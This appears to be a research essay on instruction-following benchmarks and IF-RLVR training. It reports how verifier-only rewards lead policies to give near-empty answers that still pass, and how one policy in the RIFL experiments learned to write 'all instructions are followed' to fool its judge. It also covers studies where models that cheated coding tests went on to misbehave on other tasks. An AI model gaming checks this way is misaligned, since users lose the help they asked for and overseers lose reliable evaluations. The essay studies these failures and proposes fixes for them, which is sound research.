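Researchers could build a similar test for reward models without much difficulty. For each prompt in *ConInstruct*, they could pair an answer that follows one of the conflicting constraints without comment with an answer that points out the contradiction, then see which the reward model scores higher. Agreeing on which answer should score higher would be harder. Most people would want to hear about the contradiction in the email prompt, but a user with a trivial request might prefer a quick answer.

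### What OpenAI wants from its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models increasingly need to go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. It wants them to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

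OpenAI's Model Spec has a chain of command for conflicting instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A new subsection covers how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what someone wants.

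Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage arguing that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users did not anticipate, where its abilities matter most. The passage also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise relevant facts and overlooked consequences but leave the decision to the user. In Mowshowitz's summary of the guidance, when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the likely meanings if it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative.

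For the tiramisu prompt, this guidance seems to rule out the first answer, because the user never learns about the eggs. She does learn about them from each of the other three, but the guidance doesn't clearly settle which of those is best, since one breaks an explicit limit, one delays the recipe and one changes the dish.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Benchmark developers have the same problem, because the examples everyone agrees on are the least useful for testing judgment.

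The Spec describes a goal, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The company tests how well models follow the Spec, using evaluations that Guo and Wolfe (2026) released in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* in March 2026, before the October revision. The Spec already had rules for conflicting instructions at that time. The evaluations also test policies.

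### The case for literal compliance

A user may reasonably want a model that follows instructions literally rather than using its own judgment, because literal compliance is predictable. If a developer's program accepts at most 160 characters, a single longer answer could break it, even if the model had a good reason to exceed the limit. Literal compliance also makes mistakes easier to trace. If the instruction was wrong, the user can see that and change it, whereas a wrong guess about the user's intentions may go unnoticed.

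The other main argument is about control. People are entitled to make choices that a model rates as unwise, and a model that reinterprets instructions for their own good takes some of those choices away. It also gives more influence to the company that trains it. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers a chain of command, even though some people will disagree with the result in particular cases.

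These arguments are strong when an instruction is clear and the user understands its consequences. A user who asks for no commas should get none, even if the text would read better with them. IFEval is a sensible test for instructions like this.

The arguments for literal compliance are much weaker in the cases that the benchmarks remove. When two constraints contradict each other, a model can't follow both, and if it silently picks one, it makes the user's decision for them. A user who doesn't know that tiramisu contains raw eggs hasn't chosen to take the risk of eating them. In both cases, respect for the user's control is a reason for the model to point out the problem.

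How a model should raise a problem with an instruction depends on the setting. Answering a question in a chat takes the user a few seconds, but in an automated program there may be nobody to answer. The model might then do better to follow the limit and report the problem in a separate field, if the developer has provided one.

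## When meeting the constraint defeats the request

An instruction can be clear, harmless and possible to follow, and still work against its task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear more than once. A normal recipe repeats "the", "sugar" and "mascarpone" many times, so a model has to give up part of the recipe or break the constraint. Many models prioritize the recipe, but those trained with IF-RLVR, reinforcement learning that uses a verifier's result on constraints as the reward, tend to prioritize the constraint.

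The better choice depends on whether the user is writing a word puzzle and needs the constraint met, or making dessert and needs the recipe. The verifier gives the same mark in both cases, and it would also pass the one-word answer "Tiramisu". Several research groups have found models giving answers not much more useful than that.

### Leading models with and without a constraint

Yoon and colleagues tested frontier models on IFBench for constraint satisfaction and response quality. They measured constraint satisfaction as the share of prompts whose answers passed the verifier under the loose rule. For response quality, three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each answer served the request, ignoring the constraint, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

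Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality answers. These models might have been worse at answering questions in general, so the researchers also had models answer the same requests without the constraint. Without it, all the models in this comparison got high ratings. Adding the constraint lowered their ratings, and the drop was largest for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

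Given one request on its own, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantial explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and the rating fell to 2.00. The verifier passed this answer, but it would also have passed a full explanation with five numbers in it.

DeepSeek V4 Pro can meet content requirements and constraints together when the prompt spells out both. On the *LIFT* benchmark by Goldstein and colleagues, which scores both content and form, it averaged 0.87 out of 1, the second highest of 17 models. Its poor answer on IFBench therefore seems to reflect which part of the prompt it prioritized more than a lack of ability.

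Comparing finished models can't show where this priority came from. Yoon and colleagues point out that models whose developers used reinforcement learning for instruction following, such as DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, tend to combine high constraint satisfaction with low quality. But these models also differ from the others in size, data and much else. Experiments that start from one model and change only the training provide better evidence.

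### What IF-RLVR does to a policy

IF-RLVR uses the same programs as the benchmarks, but during training:

1. Researchers take requests from a public collection and attach one or more constraints to each, avoiding combinations that contradict each other.
2. The policy writes several answers to each prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues used 16, and Yoon and colleagues used 8.
3. The verifier checks every constraint, and the reward depends on how many the answer meets.
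4. An algorithm called GRPO compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same prompt, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

None of these steps checks whether the answer serves the request. The table shows what happened when Pyatkin and colleagues applied the method to Tülu 3 8B DPO, which had already had preference training.

| Test | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
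|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The paper says that the training "slightly harms" some other results. That is fair for mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, but the score on AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark, fell by more than a third. AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests without added constraints, so the policy also got worse when there was no constraint to favour over the request.

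The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts with the constraints removed. On both benchmarks, it rated the original policy higher than the one trained with IF-RLVR, although the trained policy satisfied more constraints.

One of their examples is a word problem that asks what discount would give a flower shop the largest daily profit. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, the word "interview" five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained policy wrote the required words over and over in bold and never mentioned flowers or money. The constraints are silly, but a response could meet them and still give the solution, a discount of 19.6 yuan per pot.

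Yoon and colleagues repeated the training with five starting policies: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B DPO. They used 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. Constraint satisfaction rose and quality fell in all five cases.

| | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality (1–10) | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five policies, before | 26.98% | 4.51 | – |
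| Average of five policies, after | 44.93% | 2.96 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, before | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 tokens |
| Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, after | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 tokens |

The effect was strongest for constraints on individual words, which the starting policies satisfied least often. For these constraints, satisfaction rose most, quality fell most, and answers became much shorter. In one example, a user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The starting policy defined all four but left out the marks. The trained policy put "!?!?" before each of the four names but gave no definitions.

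Goldstein and colleagues saw the same shortening when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the training constraints released by Pyatkin and colleagues. The median length of answers to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of all answers had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8 out of 1. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911, with no word used more than four times, the policy answered "China" and received the full reward.

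These three groups are not fully independent, because all used constraints from the same source. If that source contains unusually many constraints that a very short answer can satisfy, every experiment would produce short answers. However, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) generated their own instructions in *IFDECORATOR* and found similar shortcuts.

### The factor the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraint and $y$ an answer. A policy that followed the whole prompt would choose answers according to

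$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x, y) \times p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor, $p(c \mid x, y)$, is the probability that the answer meets the constraint. For a verifiable instruction, the verifier computes this as 1 or 0. The second factor, $p(y \mid x)$, is how likely the answer would be if the user had made only the request. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Dividing each answer's product by the sum of all the products gives that answer's probability.

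Suppose that the tiramisu prompt had only three possible answers. With invented probabilities, the formula gives:

| Answer | $p(y \mid x)$ | Verifier | Product | $p(y \mid x, c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe that repeats words | 0.990 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Terse recipe with no repeated word | 0.009 | 1 | 0.009 | 90% |
| "Tiramisu" | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 10% |

The constraint rules out the full recipe. The terse recipe is nine times as probable as the single word, because it is a far more natural reply to someone who wants a recipe. The reward in IF-RLVR uses only the verifier column, where both answers get the same score.

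Although the two answers tie on reward, training favours the worse one, probably because short answers pass more reliably. Suppose a policy attempts a terse recipe 99% of the time and writes a single word 1% of the time. If the recipes avoid repetition only 5% of the time, while the single word always passes, the single word accounts for 1% of all answers but 17% of the passing ones. Training makes passing answers more likely, so it raises the share of one-word answers even though a successful recipe earns the same reward. The share can rise further if the policy learns to keep its answers short in general. This would also explain why quality fell most for the hardest constraints, where real attempts at the task fail most often.

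The second factor did fall during training. Yoon and colleagues measured it as the probability that the starting policy assigned to each answer given only the request. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability per token dropped from −1.50 to −5.91, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability per token from about 22% to 0.3%.

In one example, the request was to explain relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The starting policy listed facts about time, mass and length. The trained policy wrote one sentence about objects moving close to the speed of light, followed by "Every sentence ends with an emoji." That second sentence would be very strange to say to someone who had asked only about physics. The trained policy's answer had an average log-probability of −5.05, compared with −1.25 for the starting policy's answer.

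However, a dull, repetitive answer can be more probable than an unusually good one, so probability doesn't reliably measure quality. The formula shows that the verifier's reward has no term for how well the answer fits the request, but it doesn't show that probability is the best choice for that term.

### When the constraint makes a good answer impossible

The constraint itself may cause some of the loss in quality. Pyatkin and colleagues discuss a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary of a text will almost never have that form, so even an ideal policy would have to write a worse one to comply. The manual check of IFBench's prompts was meant to remove outright conflicts, but constraints that merely make the answer worse can remain.

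Yoon and colleagues provide a way to separate the two causes by grouping answers by whether the starting policy and the trained policy passed the verifier. On prompts that the starting policy failed and the trained policy passed, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points. The constraint may have forced part of that loss. But on prompts that both policies passed, quality still fell by 1.26 points, even though the starting policy's better answers had already met the constraint.

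One prompt of this kind asks for an explanation of a piece of Python code, with no word used more than five times. The starting policy explained the code in three sentences, while the trained policy replied only "config". Both responses met the constraint, but the first got a 7 and the second got a 1.

The paper's repaired reward, which adds a bonus based on the missing factor, gives a rough idea of how much of the 2.05-point drop in quality was unavoidable. With that reward, quality fell by only 0.28 points on prompts that went from failing to passing. However, the repaired policy passed fewer prompts, and the ones it passed may have been easier.

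Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested models on constraints that a correct answer was known to meet. They first had a model solve tasks without constraints and kept the ones it got right. They then derived five constraints from each correct answer, covering its length, keywords, method, style and structure, and gave the model the same task with those constraints added. The model had therefore already produced a correct answer that met all five.

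The table gives the percentage of solved tasks that five of the 21 models still solved. The IFEval column shows instruction-level accuracy.

| Model | IFEval | Mathematics | Multi-step factual questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 94.0 | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5 | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 |
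| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.5 | 87.2 | 69.8 | 55.6 |

The first four models all score above 90% on IFEval, but the share of coding tasks they still solved ranges from 38.2% to 92.6%. A high IFEval score is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model can keep its code working while following constraints.

Only part of this loss comes from the constraints. As a control, the researchers reworded the mathematics tasks to match the length of the constrained versions, without adding constraints. They call the resulting drop negligible. But across the six models tested, the average success rate was 94.6% on the reworded tasks and 89.4% on the constrained ones, so a longer prompt alone could account for about half of the loss in mathematics. Some of the other failures were correct solutions that the grader rejected for a missing unit or the wrong format.

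Simpler constraints also had this effect. When eight models had to include between 1 and 16 keywords in their solutions to mathematics problems, they met the keyword constraint more than 94% of the time on average, but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved without the constraint. Most of the decline came with the first five keywords.

In failed attempts, the models' attention weights were more concentrated on the constraints than in successful ones, especially near the end of the answer. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the constraints disrupts the reasoning. But the weights would look much the same if the reasoning failed first and attention then shifted to the constraints because the model had no solution to write out.

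Reinforcement learning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Among models built on Qwen2.5, those trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems tended to perform better under constraints than those trained on long worked solutions. Mathematics training rewards right answers, so a model can't earn the reward by meeting the constraints alone. The comparison covers only mathematics tasks, and the researchers describe it as preliminary.

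### How far to trust the quality ratings

Yoon and colleagues' quality ratings depend on judge models prompted to assess helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. A short answer can lose marks for depth even if the user wanted a short answer. The judges also compare the answer with the request alone, without taking the constraint into account. If a user asks for at most 20 words, a judge may rate a good 20-word answer as lacking depth, and a policy that ignores the limit can then get a better rating.

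This bias should inflate the measured loss in quality, but it can't explain all of it. The bias should matter less when both answers meet the constraint, yet quality still fell by 1.26 points in that group. Also, "config" is a bad explanation of a function even by a lenient standard of depth.

Benchmarks with more specific questions provide a further check. Yoon and colleagues tested the five policies on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which break a prompt into separate requirements. IF-RLVR improved only 14 of the 45 results. ComplexBench has a category called utility, for whether answers are useful and factually correct, and another for format and length:

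| Starting policy | Utility, before → after | Format, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.1 → 40.9 | 50.7 → 50.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | 54.9 → 50.9 | 51.5 → 55.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 → 52.6 | 55.6 → 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 63.3 → 62.6 | 57.7 → 63.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 58.9 → 50.0 | 51.4 → 55.4 |

Utility fell in every row, and format improved in four of the five. The policies that write out their reasoning lost less. IF-RLVR improved 9 of 18 results for these policies, compared with 5 of 27 for the others. Reasoning may help a policy meet a constraint without giving up the content, but the experiment doesn't test why the two groups differed.

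Goldstein and colleagues found smaller losses on two of the same benchmarks. After 180 steps of training on IFTrain, their policy's score fell from 0.392 to 0.374 on AdvancedIF and from 0.324 to 0.316 on ComplexBench, while its IFBench score rose from 0.270 to 0.430. The drops are in the same direction as Yoon and colleagues' results, but they are small enough to be weak evidence by themselves. The collapse in answer length is much clearer, and measuring it doesn't require a judge.

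Guo and colleagues also avoided rating quality. They wrote trap instructions that invite a shortcut, then used programs to recognise the shortcut in the answer. For example, one instruction asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, such as <<title>>. A policy that returns the placeholder itself has met the constraint without writing a title. The programs look for four patterns:

- *Format markers*: copying a placeholder such as [name] instead of replacing it.
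- *Lists*: writing dummy entries with no content.
- *Repetition*: repeating a letter or word to reach a required count.
- *Section markers*: copying the headings and leaving out the text.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward that used only checking programs. The share of traps in which it took the shortcut peaked at 65.7%. In their comparison of training methods, a policy could score 90.0% on IFEval and still take the shortcuts often. The researchers kept the traps out of training, so the policy could not learn to avoid them.

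The 65.7% rate on traps shows that the policy often takes a shortcut when one is available. It doesn't mean that two thirds of ordinary answers are empty, because most prompts offer no such obvious shortcut. Together with the shorter answers and lower utility scores, this result makes it unlikely that the loss of quality only reflects the judges' taste for long and creative writing.

### The released OLMo 3 models

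The experiments so far used policies that researchers trained to study the problem. Yoon and colleagues also studied OLMo 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released at several stages of training. They compared three of the models before and after the final reinforcement learning stage. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more of IFBench's constraints but answered the requests less well. Its answers were also less probable given the request alone, as in the controlled experiments.

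However, the final stage covered much more than constraints. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on these models, describes training data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation, and reinforcement learning that extended to code and general chat. Training on mathematics might have made the answers shorter or drier, and the reward for chat might have changed their style. Comparing the three pairs can't separate these effects from the verifier's.

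The OLMo 3 results show that the pattern isn't confined to small experiments with a single kind of reward. The IFBench score rose steadily through the last stage of training while the judges' ratings on the same prompts fell, so a developer who followed only IFBench would have missed the decline. The controlled experiments make it plausible that the constraint reward contributed to the decline, but how much it contributed is unknown.

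### From verifier rewards to reward models

All of these training experiments use the verifier's result as the reward. An ordinary reward model scores the whole answer, so it would normally give "config" a low score, and a policy trained with it is less likely to learn to write such answers. The losses under IF-RLVR therefore don't estimate what happens when a developer trains with an ordinary reward model.

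If a developer trains one policy with each of several candidate reward models and keeps the reward model whose policy scores highest on IFBench, the choice favours reward models that put a lot of weight on compliance, whether or not the answers remain useful. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, training raised the average policy's constraint satisfaction by 18 points but lowered its quality by 1.55 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A developer who measured only constraint satisfaction would have missed the drop in quality.

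Choosing among a handful of reward models optimizes for the measure much less than thousands of training steps do, so the damage would probably be smaller, though none of these papers measured it. A reward model that uses a verifier for part of its score lies somewhere in between, and the outcome would depend on how much weight the verifier has.

A best-of-N test has a similar gap. If a policy writes 15 good explanations of the Python code and one one-word answer, a reward model gets as much credit for picking the one-word answer as for picking a clear and compliant explanation. The policy doesn't get worse, but the user still gets the wrong answer.

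### Gaming a test and wider misconduct

A policy that learns to satisfy only the literal terms of one test might also start to behave badly on other tasks. The drop in AlpacaEval scores is a mild example of this, since it affected requests without added constraints. Researchers have used coding tests to look for more serious cases.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on programming problems whose tests could be passed by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also showed more misconduct on unrelated tests, while those that never learned to cheat did not. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this wider misconduct. Training it beforehand on documents with the same message did not, although the model then spoke approvingly of cheating.

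The spread may depend on what kind of behaviour researchers look for. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open OpenAI model to game coding tests, and its tendency to game short text tasks rose only slightly.

These experiments bear on format constraints only indirectly. In the coding experiments, the tests were supposed to show whether the program worked, and the model passed them with a program that didn't. A user who asks for exactly five numbers wants five numbers, so a policy that gives only the numbers has neglected the request but hasn't faked compliance with the constraint. If the spread depends on whether the training prompt presents the behaviour as cheating, as Jose and Stastny's result suggests, overdoing a constraint openly requested in the prompt might spread less.

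There are also reasons to expect some spread. An empty answer that earns full marks resembles a broken program that passes its tests, because in both cases training rewards the policy for leaving the real task undone. The closest evidence from models trained on constraints comes from Yang and colleagues, who found mostly small increases in sycophancy after the last training stage of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, but OLMo 3's last stage also included several other kinds of task.

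None of the IF-RLVR experiments tested for misconduct, so it remains unclear whether constraint rewards increase it. Researchers could find out with fairly little effort by running Jose and Stastny's misconduct tests on Yoon and colleagues' five policies before and after training. If misconduct scores stayed the same, the harm from constraint rewards would be limited to worse answers. If they rose, developers would also have a safety reason to change the reward.

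## Rewards that add the missing quality signal

A verifier's reward has no term for how well an answer serves the request, and researchers have tried several ways of adding one:

| Method | Signal for quality | Extra model needed during training |
|---|---|---|
| Combined reward (Pyatkin and colleagues) | Score from a preference reward model | Reward model with 8 billion parameters |
| VERIF (Peng and colleagues) | Judge's verdict on soft constraints | QwQ-32B, or a 7B substitute |
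| IFDecorator (Guo and colleagues) | Judge's verdict on whether the answer fulfils the user's intent | Qwen2.5-32B |
| RIFL (*AdvancedIF*) | Verdicts on a list of criteria | Fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick |
| CALIF (Yoon and colleagues) | Probability of the answer given only the request | None |
| LIFT-Train (Goldstein and colleagues) | Judge's verdicts on the content of each section | Gemma-4-31B |

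The projects used different starting policies, data and tests, so their headline results don't show which method is best.

### A reward model that corrects the verifier

Pyatkin and colleagues added an ordinary preference reward model to IF-RLVR. If $V$ is the verifier's reward for an answer and $S$ is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

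The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. If a prompt has one constraint worth 1 point, a good answer that follows it scores 2, an empty answer that follows it scores 0.5, and any answer that breaks it scores 0. An empty answer without commas therefore still scores higher than a complete tiramisu recipe with one comma.

| Test | Tülu 3 8B DPO before training | Verifier only | Combined reward |
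|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The combined reward prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. Some of the difference may come from the training settings, since the combined run lasted 1,100 steps and typical runs lasted about 2,000.

Here a reward model corrects the verifier, whereas in the reward model benchmarks the verifier's marks were the standard for grading reward models. Combining the two makes sense because they make different errors. The verifier counts commas perfectly but can't recognise a useless recipe. A reward model would rarely prefer one word to a full recipe, though it often misses a comma.

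To add the missing quality signal, a reward model needs to tell a good compliant answer from a poor compliant one. Neither PPE's IFEval part nor Precise IF tests this, because both only compare passing answers with failing ones, and the reward model hardly needs to detect broken constraints for this job.

A policy can game the combined reward by exploiting the reward model's biases, such as its preference for agreement or confident wording. The threshold limits this somewhat, because scores above 7 earn nothing extra. But preference training only determines the gaps between scores for the same prompt, so a fixed threshold of 7 may be easy to reach on one prompt and nearly impossible on another. Goldstein and colleagues add that a general quality score doesn't distinguish doing the task from obeying the constraint.

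### Judges for soft constraints and for intent

In VERIF, Peng and colleagues score hard and soft constraints separately. Code gives an answer a score of 1 if it meets every hard constraint, the judge model QwQ-32B gives it a score of 1 if it meets every soft constraint, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

The researchers built the training prompts from existing answers. A language model listed constraints that each answer already met, and the researchers added these to the original request. The 22,000 prompts have an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints are soft. Constraints derived from a real answer are less likely to conflict with the request than randomly attached ones.

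They trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with several versions of the reward. The last column is CFBench, which covers many types of constraint, including soft ones.

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Code and judge (VERIF) | 84.5 | 72.0 |

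Training with code alone raised the IFEval score but lowered the CFBench score. VERIF improved both, and it also raised AlpacaEval from 7.9 to 22.0. This shows that training on constraints doesn't have to damage chat ability, although the starting score was very low. The standard Tülu 3 model, which had preference training, scored 39.9 in the same evaluation. The other model trained with VERIF, a small reasoning model, slipped from 16.6 to 15.5.

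The QwQ-32B judge used eight high-end GPUs and took about 180 seconds to score each batch of 512 answers, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. A seven-billion-parameter judge trained on its judgments needed one GPU and 120 seconds, and the policy trained with this smaller judge scored 80.0 on IFEval.

Because VERIF averages its scores, a model can easily earn half the reward by meeting only the hard constraints. The judge can also be a weakness. Rewards rose fastest when the judge checked everything, and Peng and colleagues suggest that a judge may be easier to "fit or hack" than code. VERIF also doesn't directly check whether the answer fulfils the request, although some of its content constraints nearly do.

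In IFDecorator, Guo and colleagues add a module called IntentCheck, in which a judge works out what the user wants and decides whether the answer provides it. The reward is 1 only if the answer passes IntentCheck and every constraint check, so an empty answer gets no partial credit for the constraints it meets.

IntentCheck lowered the shortcut rate from 14.5% to 7.6% on the researchers' trap instructions, which invite shortcuts. It also reduced compliance, with Qwen2.5-7B reaching 83.7% on IFEval, compared with 90.0% without IntentCheck. The model's average on 12 general benchmarks barely changed, from 66.95 to 67.18.

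Training took about 35 hours on eight GPUs, and the judges ran on eight more. A 7B judge also reduced the shortcuts substantially, but the general average fell to 64.7.

The traps detect only four known patterns, so a policy that found a new way to fool the judge could look safe on all of them.

### Rubrics

A rubric divides a request into separate yes-or-no criteria, much like the checklists in RLCF. One rubric in *AdvancedIF*, for a list of hikes in the Ozarks, requires the answer to recommend five to eight hikes, order them from shortest to longest, and replace two trails from the previous turn. Counting hikes would be hard for a simple program, but a judge can check each criterion fairly easily.

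The paper's training method, RIFL, has three parts:

1. Human experts write rubrics for thousands of prompts, and a fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick model learns to write rubrics for new ones.
2. A second copy of the model learns to check answers from the experts' verdicts. This raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728.
3. The policy earns 1 if the second model finds that its answer meets every criterion, and 0 otherwise.

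RIFL raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on the paper's own benchmark from 51.4% to 58.1%, and on MultiChallenge, a separate test of conversations, from 37.4% to 40.3%. The model's IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9% to 90.0%, so a developer who ran only IFEval would have missed these gains.

The researchers also tried giving partial credit based on the share of criteria met. This reward averaged 53.6%, but it beat the all-or-nothing reward on instructions carried over from earlier turns, 64.4% to 56.4%. The best reward may therefore depend on the kind of instruction.

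Early in the experiments, the policy learned to write sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer contain no artefacts such as long self-evaluations and that it not break off at the end. They report that this solved the problem, based on a qualitative comparison of the answers. The fix depended on someone noticing the trick, and a subtler one might go unnoticed.

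### CALIF

Yoon and colleagues wanted a quality signal that needs no judge. Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), uses the probability of the answer given only the request, the factor that the verifier's reward leaves out. Training already keeps a frozen copy of the starting policy, which can calculate this probability.

The measure is the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, where values closer to zero mean more predictable text. Before training, the frozen policy generates two reference answers for each prompt, the first from the request and the constraint, and the second from the request alone. CALIF then scores both as replies to the request alone, using the first answer's score as the lower bound $\ell_0$ and the second's as the upper bound $\ell_1$.

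During training, an answer with verifier reward $r_{\text{ver}}$ and average log-probability $\ell$ earns

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r_{\text{ver}} + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r_{\text{ver}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The bonus $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, there is no bonus. Answers up to $\ell_1$ then keep the verifier's reward, and the rest get 0.

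Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe without commas, and the reference answers give $\ell_0 = -1.2$ and $\ell_1 = -0.9$. With invented values for four answers, the rewards are:

| Answer | $\ell$ | Verifier's reward | CALIF's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tiramisu" | −5.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Complete recipe without commas | −1.0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Complete recipe with commas | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Enjoy your tiramisu." repeated 50 times | −0.3 | 1 | 0 |

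The one-word answer's reward is only 0.1 lower than the recipe's. That gap can be enough to favor the recipe in training, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and once they all meet the constraint, the bonus is the main remaining difference between their rewards. Yoon and colleagues tried bonuses from 0.001 to 1, and every bonus raised constraint satisfaction while preserving quality.

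Averaged over the same five policies as in their IF-RLVR experiments, the results were:

| | Before training | IF-RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction on IFBench | 26.98% | 44.93% | 34.64% |
| Response quality (1–10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Results improved on three rubric benchmarks | – | 14 of 45 | 40 of 45 |

CALIF kept a little under half of the gain in constraint satisfaction and avoided the loss of quality. For the prompt about preludes and ballads, the CALIF and IF-RLVR policies both put "!?!?" before each name, but only the CALIF policy defined the terms.

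Three of the five results that didn't improve were in ComplexBench's utility category, where none of the five policies gained or lost more than a point. CALIF therefore seems to preserve the usefulness of the starting policy's answers without adding to it. This is expected from its design, because the starting policy sets both bounds.

Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B show why both bounds are needed:

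| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |
| Bonus that grows with likelihood, no bounds | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |

Adding the missing factor directly, without any bounds, replaced one form of reward hacking with another. The policy learned to write long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. Quality fell even lower than the 2.16 reached under IF-RLVR with the same model.

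A simpler remedy would be to strengthen the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With the same model, a penalty 50 times the usual strength kept quality at 3.98 but raised constraint satisfaction to only 23.00%. The model satisfied the constraints on about two more of the 300 prompts than before training, compared with about 20 more with CALIF.

The researchers also replaced the likelihood bonus with a bonus for answers that a judge rated above its average. The judge was either the starting policy or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

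| Starting policy and bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO, CALIF | 29.78% | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO, self-judge | 28.11% | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO, larger judge | 26.89% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, CALIF | 43.33% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, self-judge | 39.33% | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, larger judge | 41.00% | 5.32 |

Models trained with CALIF satisfied more constraints, while those trained with judges usually received higher quality ratings. Those ratings may somewhat overstate the benefit of training with judges, because the training judges used the same scoring prompt as the final evaluation. CALIF has a clearer advantage in compute, since it needs at most one extra pass through the frozen policy for each answer.

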